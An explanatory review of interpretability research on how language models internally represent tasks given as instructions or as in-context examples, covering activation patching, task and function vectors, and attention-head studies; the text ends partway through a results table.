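# How language models represent instructions, compared with tasks learned from examples in the prompt

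## Two ways to give a language model a task

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. People usually give it a task in that text, called the prompt. They commonly either write an instruction or write a few worked examples, called demonstrations, and let the model continue the series.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Their first prompt is an instruction followed by a query, "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:". Their second gives three solved examples, "Q: Japan A: Tokyo", "Q: Chile A: Santiago" and "Q: France A: Paris", followed by the same query, "Q: Egypt A:". In both cases the next word should be "Cairo". The prompts share only the query, which doesn't specify the task on its own, since "Africa" or "Arabic" would also be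 reasonable continuations.

Davidson and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from Llama, Meta's family of openly released models, on about 50 simple tasks. On average, it got 8% of answers right from the query alone, 85% after ten examples, and 85% with the instructions that worked best for it. By the time the model produces "Cairo", something inside it must represent "give the capital", and both instructions and examples must be able to produce it. They use the term task representation for the information in the network that brings about the right mapping from query to answer, as distinct from the answer itself. Identical answers don't show whether instructions and examples produce the same task representation.

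In-context learning (ICL) means doing a task from information in the prompt, without changing the network's parameters (its weights). Strictly, the term covers both instructions and examples, but it usually means learning from examples, and it has that meaning here unless stated otherwise.

### Inside the model

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each token position keeps one running vector all the way up, the residual stream. A layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks,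 write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through the layer, with the attention output already added.

The attention part consists of attention heads working in parallel. This Llama has 32 in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. A head compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at the positions up to and including it, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to mix information from these positions and adds the result to the current residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. If the vector at the last colon of the example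 prompt contains any information about Japan and Tokyo, attention heads moved it there, which is one reason so much of the research concerns heads.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the Egypt prompts, the relevant probability is that of "Cairo" after the last colon.

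Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any point is the token's starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added since. A researcher can therefore isolate a single head's output, sum the outputs of several heads, or add such a sum to the stream in another run. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the instruction prompt, the model computes its state at the colon after "city" without access to the word "Egypt", so any task information in that state cannot depend on the query. At the final colon, the model has access to the whole prompt, and its state may already combine the task, "capital of", with the answer, "Cairo".

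### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first pretrain these networks to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of instructions and responses, and raises the probability of each response given its instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the baseline. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

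A base model continues text, so it may not carry out a request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model may follow with a request for a cake recipe, as if it were extending a list. They used an automatic judge to compare responses from base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The base model Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the time, and the base model OLMo-7B won 4.7%.

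Language models can learn a task from examples without instruction tuning, an ability that GPT-3, a base model, made famous in 2020. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) repeats the usual account, that base models can pick up a task from a few examples and instruction tuning adds the ability to act on a request. Davidson and colleagues hold a similar view, calling in-context learning from demonstrations "more primal".

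Much of the link between instructions and responses seems to be in place before any tuning, but responses of the desired kind remain too improbable for the model to produce them. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs as a base model and 77.4% after instruction tuning, and OLMo-7B did so for 74.5% and 74.3%. Consistent with this, when they trained both base models on responses alone, with the instructions deleted, the win rate rose to about 43%.

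The accuracies that Davidson and colleagues report support the same conclusion. Their five base models averaged 55% to 82% across the task set when given an instruction, and 13% to 18% when given only the query. The figures with instructions somewhat overstate the base models' ability, because they come from the five instructions that worked best for each model and task, the tasks have short answers (unlike writing a recipe), and the "Q:" and "A:" frame already signals that a short answer should follow. Still, a base model that gets most of these tasks right from a sentence of instruction must be extracting the task from that sentence somehow. Post-training raised Llama-2-7B's average from 58% to 77%, but OLMo-2-7B's only from 82% to 84%.

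A "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open training pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material, an extension to longer texts, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The developers deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining mix, so the released base model has already seen instructions with responses. Hewitt and colleagues remarked in 2024 that this was becoming common, and chose OLMo-7B partly because its developers had not intentionally included such data. Comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore isolates the effect of post-training, but doesn't necessarily show how a model that has never seen instruction data differs from one that has.

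### Activation patching

An activation is a vector that the network computes while it processes a prompt. Comparing activations can show that they differ between tasks. To test whether an activation affects the model's output, researchers use activation patching, which means recording the activation in one run and inserting it into another.

To test whether an attention head carries the task in the example prompt, a researcher first runs the model on three correct country-capital pairs followed by a query, and stores the head's output at the last colon. The researcher then runs the model on a spoiled prompt, which pairs the same countries with shuffled capitals (Japan with Paris, Chile with Tokyo, France with Santiago) before "Q: Egypt A:", so the model has little reason to answer "Cairo". Finally, the researcher runs the spoiled prompt again, replacing that head's output with the stored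 one and letting the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If this raises the probability of "Cairo" from, say, 5% to 40%, the head has a causal indirect effect (CIE) of 0.35.

The spoiled prompt should remove the task but otherwise differ from the good one as little as possible. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) does this for antonyms. Its good prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and its spoiled one pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which keeps the answers but removes the relation. The equivalent for an instruction is to replace it with text that gives no hint of the task.

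If the first run also ended in Egypt, the stored activation might contain "Cairo", and moving it would prove nothing about capitals in general. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) avoid this problem in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* by recording the activation with a dummy query. In the running example, the first run could end in Peru instead. If the patched Egypt prompt then yields Cairo rather than Lima, the patch carried the task and not the first run's answer.

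Researchers also patch from the spoiled run into the good one and measure how much performance drops, which tests whether the model needed the component. Restoring the answer shows only that the component can produce the behaviour, and the two results often disagree. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways, so a small effect from removing one head is weak evidence that the head plays no part.

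### Three tests for a task representation

People who claim to have found a task representation may have any of three findings in mind:

1. **It can be decoded.** A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from many prompts. The probe can then tell from the activations of a new prompt whether the task is capitals or, say, antonyms.
2. **It causes the behaviour when moved.** Patched into a prompt that does not specify the task, it makes the model do the task.
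3. **It is the same across ways of stating the task.** The instruction and the three examples lead to the same internal object.

In the third test, "the same" can mean that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for vectors at right angles). It can also mean that the same attention heads produce both vectors, or that one can replace the other in a patching experiment with equal effect. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar but less demanding test for interpretability work in general, in which the effect of patching a component should remain stable when the prompt is reworded. Switching from an instruction to a list of examples changes the prompt much more than rewording does.

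A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two on prompts made of examples, using Google's Gemma models. Simple classifiers could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated, using activations from throughout the prompt. But patching activations into a new prompt made the model perform the task only when they came from certain tokens, notably the colon just before the answer.

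*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar result by splitting activations into simpler features. Perturbing many of the features that a probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, although a smaller shared set affected both. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where patching activations flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. The final layer showed the reverse pattern. Image models differ from language models, but the logic of probing and patching is the same in both, and neither a successful nor a failed probe shows whether an activation has a causal role.

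The most directly relevant evidence on instructions and examples comes from Opiełka and colleagues, who studied function vectors, which sum the outputs of the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on a task. These vectors pass the causal test. Yet for the same relation, such as antonymy, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the vector from multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of prompt consisted of examples, so the third test can fail even when no prompt contains an instruction. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose output stayed stable across formats, but in each of their four models, at most four of the 20 most stable heads were also among the 20 with the largest causal effect.

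A claim that instructions and examples "share a representation" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which test it is based on. A probe that detects the capitals task in both Egypt prompts would show that the model represents the task both times, but not whether it then uses the same mechanism to produce "Cairo".

### Names for the vectors

Some terms in this field have two meanings. Hendel and colleagues use "task vector" for the activation that they move between prompts, and acknowledge in a footnote that Ilharco and colleagues had coined the term in 2023 for a direction in the space of a model's weights. Both uses are still current. "Instruction vector" also refers to activations in *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026), but elsewhere it can refer to a difference in weights.

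The two kinds of object have little in common. An activation arises while the model processes one particular prompt, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama a residual-stream state has 4,096 numbers. A weight difference covers up to all 8 billion parameters and alters the model's behaviour on every prompt. From here on the terms have these fixed meanings:

| Term | Kind of object | Definition |
|---|---|---|
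| Task vector | Activation | The residual-stream state at the last prompt token after demonstrations |
| Function vector (FV) | Activation | The sum of the average outputs of the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on a task; a demonstration FV or an instruction FV, according to the prompt that it came from |
| Instruction vector (IV) | Activation | The residual-stream states at the last token of an instruction, before the model reaches the query |
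| Weight difference | Parameters | The weights of a tuned model minus those of its base model; a chat vector if the tuned model is a chat model |

An instruction FV and an instruction vector are easy to confuse. In the Egypt prompt, the instruction FV comes from selected attention heads at the final colon, after "Egypt", while the instruction vector comes from the whole residual stream at the earlier colon, after "city".

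## Patching experiments on examples: task vectors and function vectors

After reading ten country-capital pairs, a model could get from "Egypt" to "Cairo" in at least two ways. It could go back to the examples once it has the query and look for whatever resembles Egypt. Or it could condense the examples into a rule first and then apply the rule to Egypt. Hendel and colleagues argued that models do something close to the latter, and wrote the claim as an equation:

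$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query. The first step, $\mathcal{A}$, condenses the examples into a vector $\theta$ without using the query. The second step, $f$, answers the query using only $\theta$. The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this split, since every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

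### Condensing the examples into one vector

Hendel and colleagues put an arrow between each input and output, as in "France → Paris", so the last arrow has the same role as the last colon in the Egypt prompt. They ran the model on the examples plus a dummy query and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. Then they ran it on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's residual stream at layer $L$ with the saved one. After that layer, the model could use only the query and the saved vector. Blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query worked poorly.

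They picked $L$ by trying each layer on a separate set of prompts. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, whatever their size. That fits the two-step account, because a vector taken from too low a layer would not yet contain the task, and one inserted too high would leave too few layers to apply it.

The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers (letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge) in seven base models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector patched in, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt, while they reached only 10–20% from the query alone. On country capitals, LLaMA-13B scored 17% from the query alone, 84% with the vector and 86% with the examples.

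Some individual results were much worse. Pythia-2.8B translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from the examples, but only 26% from the vector. In a few cases, the vector did better than the examples. Pythia-12B named the next letter of the alphabet with 96% accuracy from the vector and 76% from the examples.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task while patching in the vector of another. With examples that turned verbs into the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the vector strongly affects the output, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it alone, because the patch erases any information from the examples that the model had already gathered at that position.

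The vectors can sometimes be read by converting them directly into vocabulary scores. The top ten tokens for LLaMA-13B's capitals vector included "Paris", "capital" and "cities". Pythia-12B's top tokens were mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in", but its vector still raised accuracy on capitals from 19% to 58%.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

A task vector is a complete residual-stream state, so it includes all the information at that position, whether or not it is relevant to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a more selective representation. They also started with whole states, averaging the state at the final token over many antonym prompts. They then gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a query with no examples. Adding the average at layer 12 made the model produce antonyms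 24.3% of the time. They next examined individual attention heads.

For each task $t$, they collected prompts $P_t$ with correct examples, keeping only those where the model ranked the right answer first. They recorded the output $a_{\ell j}$ of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token, and averaged it:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts end in different queries, so averaging does the job of Hendel and colleagues' dummy query: no single answer can account for much of the result. Next they measured each head's CIE on prompts with shuffled answers, patching in the head's average output:

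$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

In this formula, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the model's probability for the correct answer $y$ given the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$. Averaging a head's CIE over prompts, and then over tasks, gives its average indirect effect. Todd and colleagues ranked all the heads by this figure, kept a small set $\mathcal{A}$ from the top, and summed their average outputs to get the function vector for the task:

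$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of heads is the same for every task. Only their average outputs differ between, say, capitals and antonyms.

The Egypt prompt can serve as an illustration. All the numbers here are invented, and the vectors have two entries instead of thousands. On three good prompts about capitals, head A outputs (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.0), which average to (1.0, 0.2). With shuffled capitals before "Q: Egypt A:", the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05. Patching in each head's average changes that as follows:

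| Head | Average output on good prompts | Probability of "Cairo" after patching | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.17 | 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.13 | 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.04 | 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01 |

On another shuffled prompt, ending in Norway, head A has a CIE of 0.08, so its average for capitals is 0.10. If its average for antonyms is 0.06, its average indirect effect over the two tasks is 0.08. Suppose the researcher keeps two heads, and A and B have the highest average indirect effects. The function vector for capitals is then (1.0, 0.2) + (0.2, 0.9) = (1.2, 1.1). To use it, the researcher runs the bare query "Q: Egypt A:" and adds the vector to the residual stream at the last colon. A state of (0.5, −0.3) becomes (1.7, 0.8), which the remaining layers then process.

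In the real experiments, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, 20 for Llama-2-7B and 100 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-J's ten sat mainly in the early-middle layers and attended mostly to the example answers, which in the Egypt prompt would be "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris". The team added the vector about a third of the way up the network. Average accuracies on six tasks, capitals among them, were:

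| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus FV | Query alone | Query plus FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model got right after ten correct examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The query alone is a harder test than a shuffled prompt. A shuffled prompt about capitals still consists of countries and capitals, so the model can infer what kind of answer to give and sometimes guess the task. In GPT-J, the averaged whole state from the team's first attempt scored 79.5% on shuffled prompts but only 9.5% on the query alone.

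The 57.5% figure isn't directly comparable with Hendel and colleagues' 80–90%, so the gap doesn't show that task vectors work better. The tasks, models and operations all differ. Hendel and colleagues overwrote the state at the last token, while Todd and colleagues added to it, leaving in place whatever the bare query had put there.

Function vectors also work in prompts formatted quite differently from the ones they came from. Across 20 other prompt layouts, GPT-J's average accuracy on bare queries was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without. In running text such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. So one vector can trigger a task in many formats. Yet Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors extracted from different formats can be nearly at right angles.

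Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues took this to mean that the vector triggers further computation in the layers that follow, rather than directly promoting certain output words. They also found that the vectors often encode the kind of word the task calls for, but that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

Results from newer models vary a lot. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors for naming a country's capital reach 100% accuracy in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model and 48% in a base Mistral model. For capitalizing a word, accuracy is 100% and 6%, respectively. The two models come from different developers, so the gap can't be attributed to instruction tuning.

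### Which heads matter

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. If "Japan Tokyo" appeared earlier and the current token is "Japan", an induction head raises the probability of "Tokyo". At the last colon of the Egypt prompt, an induction head would attend to the tokens that followed earlier colons, including "Tokyo", "Santiago" and "Paris". But copying any of these would give a wrong answer, since "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

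In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that induction heads help models learn from context. They found that in small models these heads appear in training just as the models get better at using context. Crosbie and Shutova found further evidence in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Disabling even a few induction heads cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. On ordinary language tasks, the models then did little better with examples than without them.

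Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with FV heads, the heads that carry function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and an FV score. For the induction score, they fed the model a random string of 50 tokens, repeated once, and measured how much the head attended, during the repeat, to the token it should copy. For the FV score, they used Todd and colleagues' CIE, averaged over many tasks.

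The top 2% of heads by each score were mostly different. Seven of the models had no overlap, and the other five had 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads can therefore also remove some of the FV mechanism.

To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while sparing the top 2% of FV heads, and then did the reverse. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average across all tasks, which removes anything specific to the current task. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to pick the heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling FV heads still reduced it severely. The gap grew with model size, and in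 the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Much of the conflict with earlier work comes from different definitions of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads on that measure in models above 345 million parameters, but that FV heads mattered more for the ability to do a task from examples.

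Overlap between the two kinds of head could also explain Crosbie and Shutova's result on language tasks, since Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar drop when they ablated induction heads without excluding FV heads. It is a less obvious explanation for the result on abstract patterns, because matching patterns is what induction heads do, and Yin and Steinhardt tested only natural-language tasks.

The two mechanisms may also be connected through training. In checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many eventual FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no FV heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that induction helps models develop the FV mechanism, but they did not test whether FV heads would still form without it.

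A high CIE shows that a head helps, but it doesn't show how the head helps. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates two contributions that earlier research had identified by altering prompts. Task recognition means working out which answers are possible, such as the labels "positive" and "negative" for reviews. Task learning means working out which label goes with which review.

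Their scores use the fact that each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector $W^y$, which the model compares with the final residual stream to score that token. The output vectors of the possible labels $\mathbb{Y}$ span a small subspace. For a head output $a$ and correct label $y^*$, the scores are:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (W^{y^*} - W^{y'})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a \rVert}$$

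A head with a high recognition score (TR) writes strongly into the label subspace. A head with a high learning score (TL) favours the correct label over the other labels in that subspace.

Yang and colleagues then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind, mainly in Llama-3-8B, on seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of outputs that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, and learning heads more to the query. The top recognition heads were mostly the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied.

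Induction heads resembled recognition heads. Disabling them caused large losses here too, mostly because the model stopped producing valid labels. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, because removing the top induction heads also removes high-ranking recognition heads. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result.

These findings make a successful patch harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues added up the outputs of recognition heads and inserted the sum into a prompt without examples, classification accuracy recovered to about the level reached with examples. So a vector can restore performance on a classification task largely by indicating which answers are allowed, and the model can then use its existing knowledge to choose among them. Vectors from the learning heads worked better when the task was to write reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list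 of answers.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) sorts task-sensitive heads in models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Todd and colleagues' ranking favours heads that raise the probability of the correct answer, so a function vector built from the top-ranked heads may leave out part of what the model does with the examples.

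### Limits of a single fixed vector

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of what a task vector can't do. They conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt.

They derived this for simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on a toy problem: given pairs of vectors related by $y = Wx$, predict $y$ for a new $x$. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be the example inputs and outputs, and let $\beta$ be a list of weights. The task vector then contains one blended input $X\beta$ and one blended output $Y\beta$. From this one pair, the model in effect estimates the rule as

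$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the vector $Y\beta$. As a result, it cannot represent most tasks that run in both directions. If a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must be multiples of the same vector, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice to $y$ multiplies it by $c^2$ and must also return $y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The only two-way rules it can represent are therefore copying ($x = y$) and negation ($x = -y$).

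Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B. A task vector for turning lower-case letters into capitals reached 91% accuracy, and one for the reverse reached 99%. When the prompt mixed both directions (a → A, B → b), the model scored 100% with the examples but 55% with the vector, typically giving the right letter in the wrong case. Mixing singular-to-plural with plural-to-singular gave 76% with the examples and 51% with the vector. The vector was much more accurate on copying letters (98%) and antonyms (73%), as the theory predicts if antonyms behave roughly like negation.

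The proof covers linear attention, not the networks people use. A vector might also fail on mixed tasks for other reasons, such as a task that depends on a condition being harder to condense. Some of the mixed tasks were hard even with the examples in the prompt. Llama-7B scored only 52% this way when present and past tense were mixed.

If a task vector amounts to one example, adding several should help more than adding one. Dong and colleagues put a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt in Llama-13B. With four examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 81.5% with no vectors, 84.7% with one at the last arrow, and 85.6% with one at every arrow. On the two-way tasks, accuracy was 67.2% with no vectors, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with one at every arrow. The extra vectors helped a little, but accuracy on the two-way tasks remained far from perfect.

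### Interventions that depend on the query

A fixed vector adds the same values to the model's state whether the query is Egypt or Peru. Two methods from 2026 compute a new vector for each query instead. In one of them, from *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) record the model's final state for many queries with and without examples. They then fit a linear map that takes the state without examples and predicts how adding examples would change it. Over eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods.

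Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity. A head's output is a weighted average over earlier tokens, so it splits into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the examples. The examples therefore scale down the head's normal output and add $b$ to it. Xiong and colleagues found that $w$ and $b$ are fairly stable across queries for a given task. They averaged both over 32 prompts, for every head and layer, and applied the averages to prompts without examples. They call the full set of scalings and shifts a task operator. The averages are fixed, but their effect depends on the query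 because $w$ multiplies the head's output for that query.

The benefit depends on the task. These are accuracies for Qwen3-8B, with eight examples:

| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Reverse | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
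| Deduplicate | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |

A fixed vector recovers nearly all the benefit of the examples on a simple mapping such as converting text to upper case. It does much worse at reversing a sequence or solving the mathematics problems in MATH500, where the operator recovers most of that benefit.

The operator also intervenes in far more places than a vector does. It acts in every layer, and on the tokens of the query and the answer as well as the fixed parts of the prompt. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed parts in the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy stayed at 67.2% on translation but fell from 39.1% to 7.8% on reversal. So a good part of the operator's advantage on reversal comes from where it acts, and not only from its dependence on the query.

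In the same restricted setting, using only the scaling or only the shift brought translation, reversal and upper case down to 0%. This shows that the operator's two parts don't work separately. Adding a vector can still work for upper case, where an ordinary function vector reached 94.5% in this model.

### Choosing heads by their deviation from average attention

Todd and colleagues' method for finding heads requires spoiled prompts, and it takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate patched run for each head on each prompt. With 37 tasks and 100 prompts per task, as in Yin and Steinhardt's scoring, scoring a model with 1,024 heads takes almost 3.8 million runs.

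*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) proposes a method that takes less compute. It first measures each head's average attention from one kind of token to another over a large body of text. It then uses these averages to predict what the head would output for a given prompt if it treated those tokens as it usually does, ignoring their order. A head's deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between its actual output and this prediction. Heads with large deviations are doing something specific to the prompt.

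Prompts made of examples depend heavily on attention that deviates from its predicted average. When Adler and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's attention with the predicted average, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by 9.9 on prompts with five examples, compared with 2.4 on natural text. Choosing heads by deviation and inserting their deviations as a function vector was about as accurate as choosing heads by CIE, and took less computation because it needed only a single forward pass.

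Deviation is a less specific criterion than CIE. In a general ranking of GPT-2's 144 heads, the top 20 included three induction heads, but also five heads that mainly pass on information about token positions. But the method requires no spoiled prompts, so it could be useful for instructions, which have no example answers to shuffle.

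## Attention heads compared: instructions against examples

Davidson and colleagues found ways to corrupt an instruction, which has no example answers to shuffle. This let them build function vectors from instructions as well as from examples, and then check whether the same attention heads produce both.

### Building a function vector from an instruction

The experiments cover 50 tasks, most of them from Todd and colleagues' collection. Besides capitals and antonyms, they include translating single words, picking the animal out of a list of objects, and naming the last of five words. The 12 models come from the Llama and OLMo-2 families and have 1 to 8 billion parameters. Five are base models, and the other seven are post-trained versions of them.

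A model may respond well to one wording and badly to another, so Davidson and colleagues collected many instructions for each task. They gave solved examples to Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, and asked it to infer the task and write ten instructions for a smaller model. They did this 20 times with a limit of ten words per instruction and 20 times without a limit, which gave roughly 200 short and 200 longer candidates per task before they removed duplicates. For the task of naming a country's capital, the short ones included "Map country names to their capitals" and the vaguer "Identify the administrative center". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that produced the highest accuracy.

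To spoil a prompt, they replaced the instruction with text that says nothing about the task but has about the same length, and about the same probability under the model. The probability of a text $q$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each token after the ones before it:

$$P(q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(w_l \mid w_1, \dots, w_{l-1})$$

Matching both properties matters because a much longer or much less probable text could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the task. They used three kinds of replacement, illustrated here for the instruction "Country to capital city correlation":

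| Replacement | How the researchers obtained it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Sampled from the model one at a time, each about as probable in its place as the original token | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Real text | Picked from a large set of fragments of Wikipedia articles | "A major German defensive position" |
| Another task's instruction | Picked from the instructions written for the other tasks | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

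An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, so heads that stand out against this baseline should carry information about the particular task. Random tokens and Wikipedia fragments don't indicate a task, so heads that carry the general information that there is one can stand out as well. In practice, the top heads differed little between the three baselines, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the results.

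They then followed Todd and colleagues' procedure. For the Egypt query, this means averaging a head's output at the last colon across prompts with instructions to name a country's capital, then inserting that average into a prompt such as "A major German defensive position Q: Egypt A:" to measure the head's CIE.

For each task, the team computed the heads' average outputs from 100 successful prompts and measured the effects on 25 spoiled prompts. They averaged the effects over tasks, over short and long instructions, and over the three kinds of replacement, then kept the 20 heads with the highest average effect in each model. They also ran the original procedure on prompts with ten examples. This gave each model 20 "instruction heads" and 20 "example heads", which supply an instruction FV and a demonstration FV for each task.

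### How well instruction vectors work

The table gives average accuracy over all the tasks without an added vector. The instruction column gives the average for the five best instructions.

| Model | Query alone | Ten shuffled examples | Ten correct examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18% | 13% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16% | 17% | 69% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 15% | 75% | 71% |
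| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11% | 19% | 79% | 83% |
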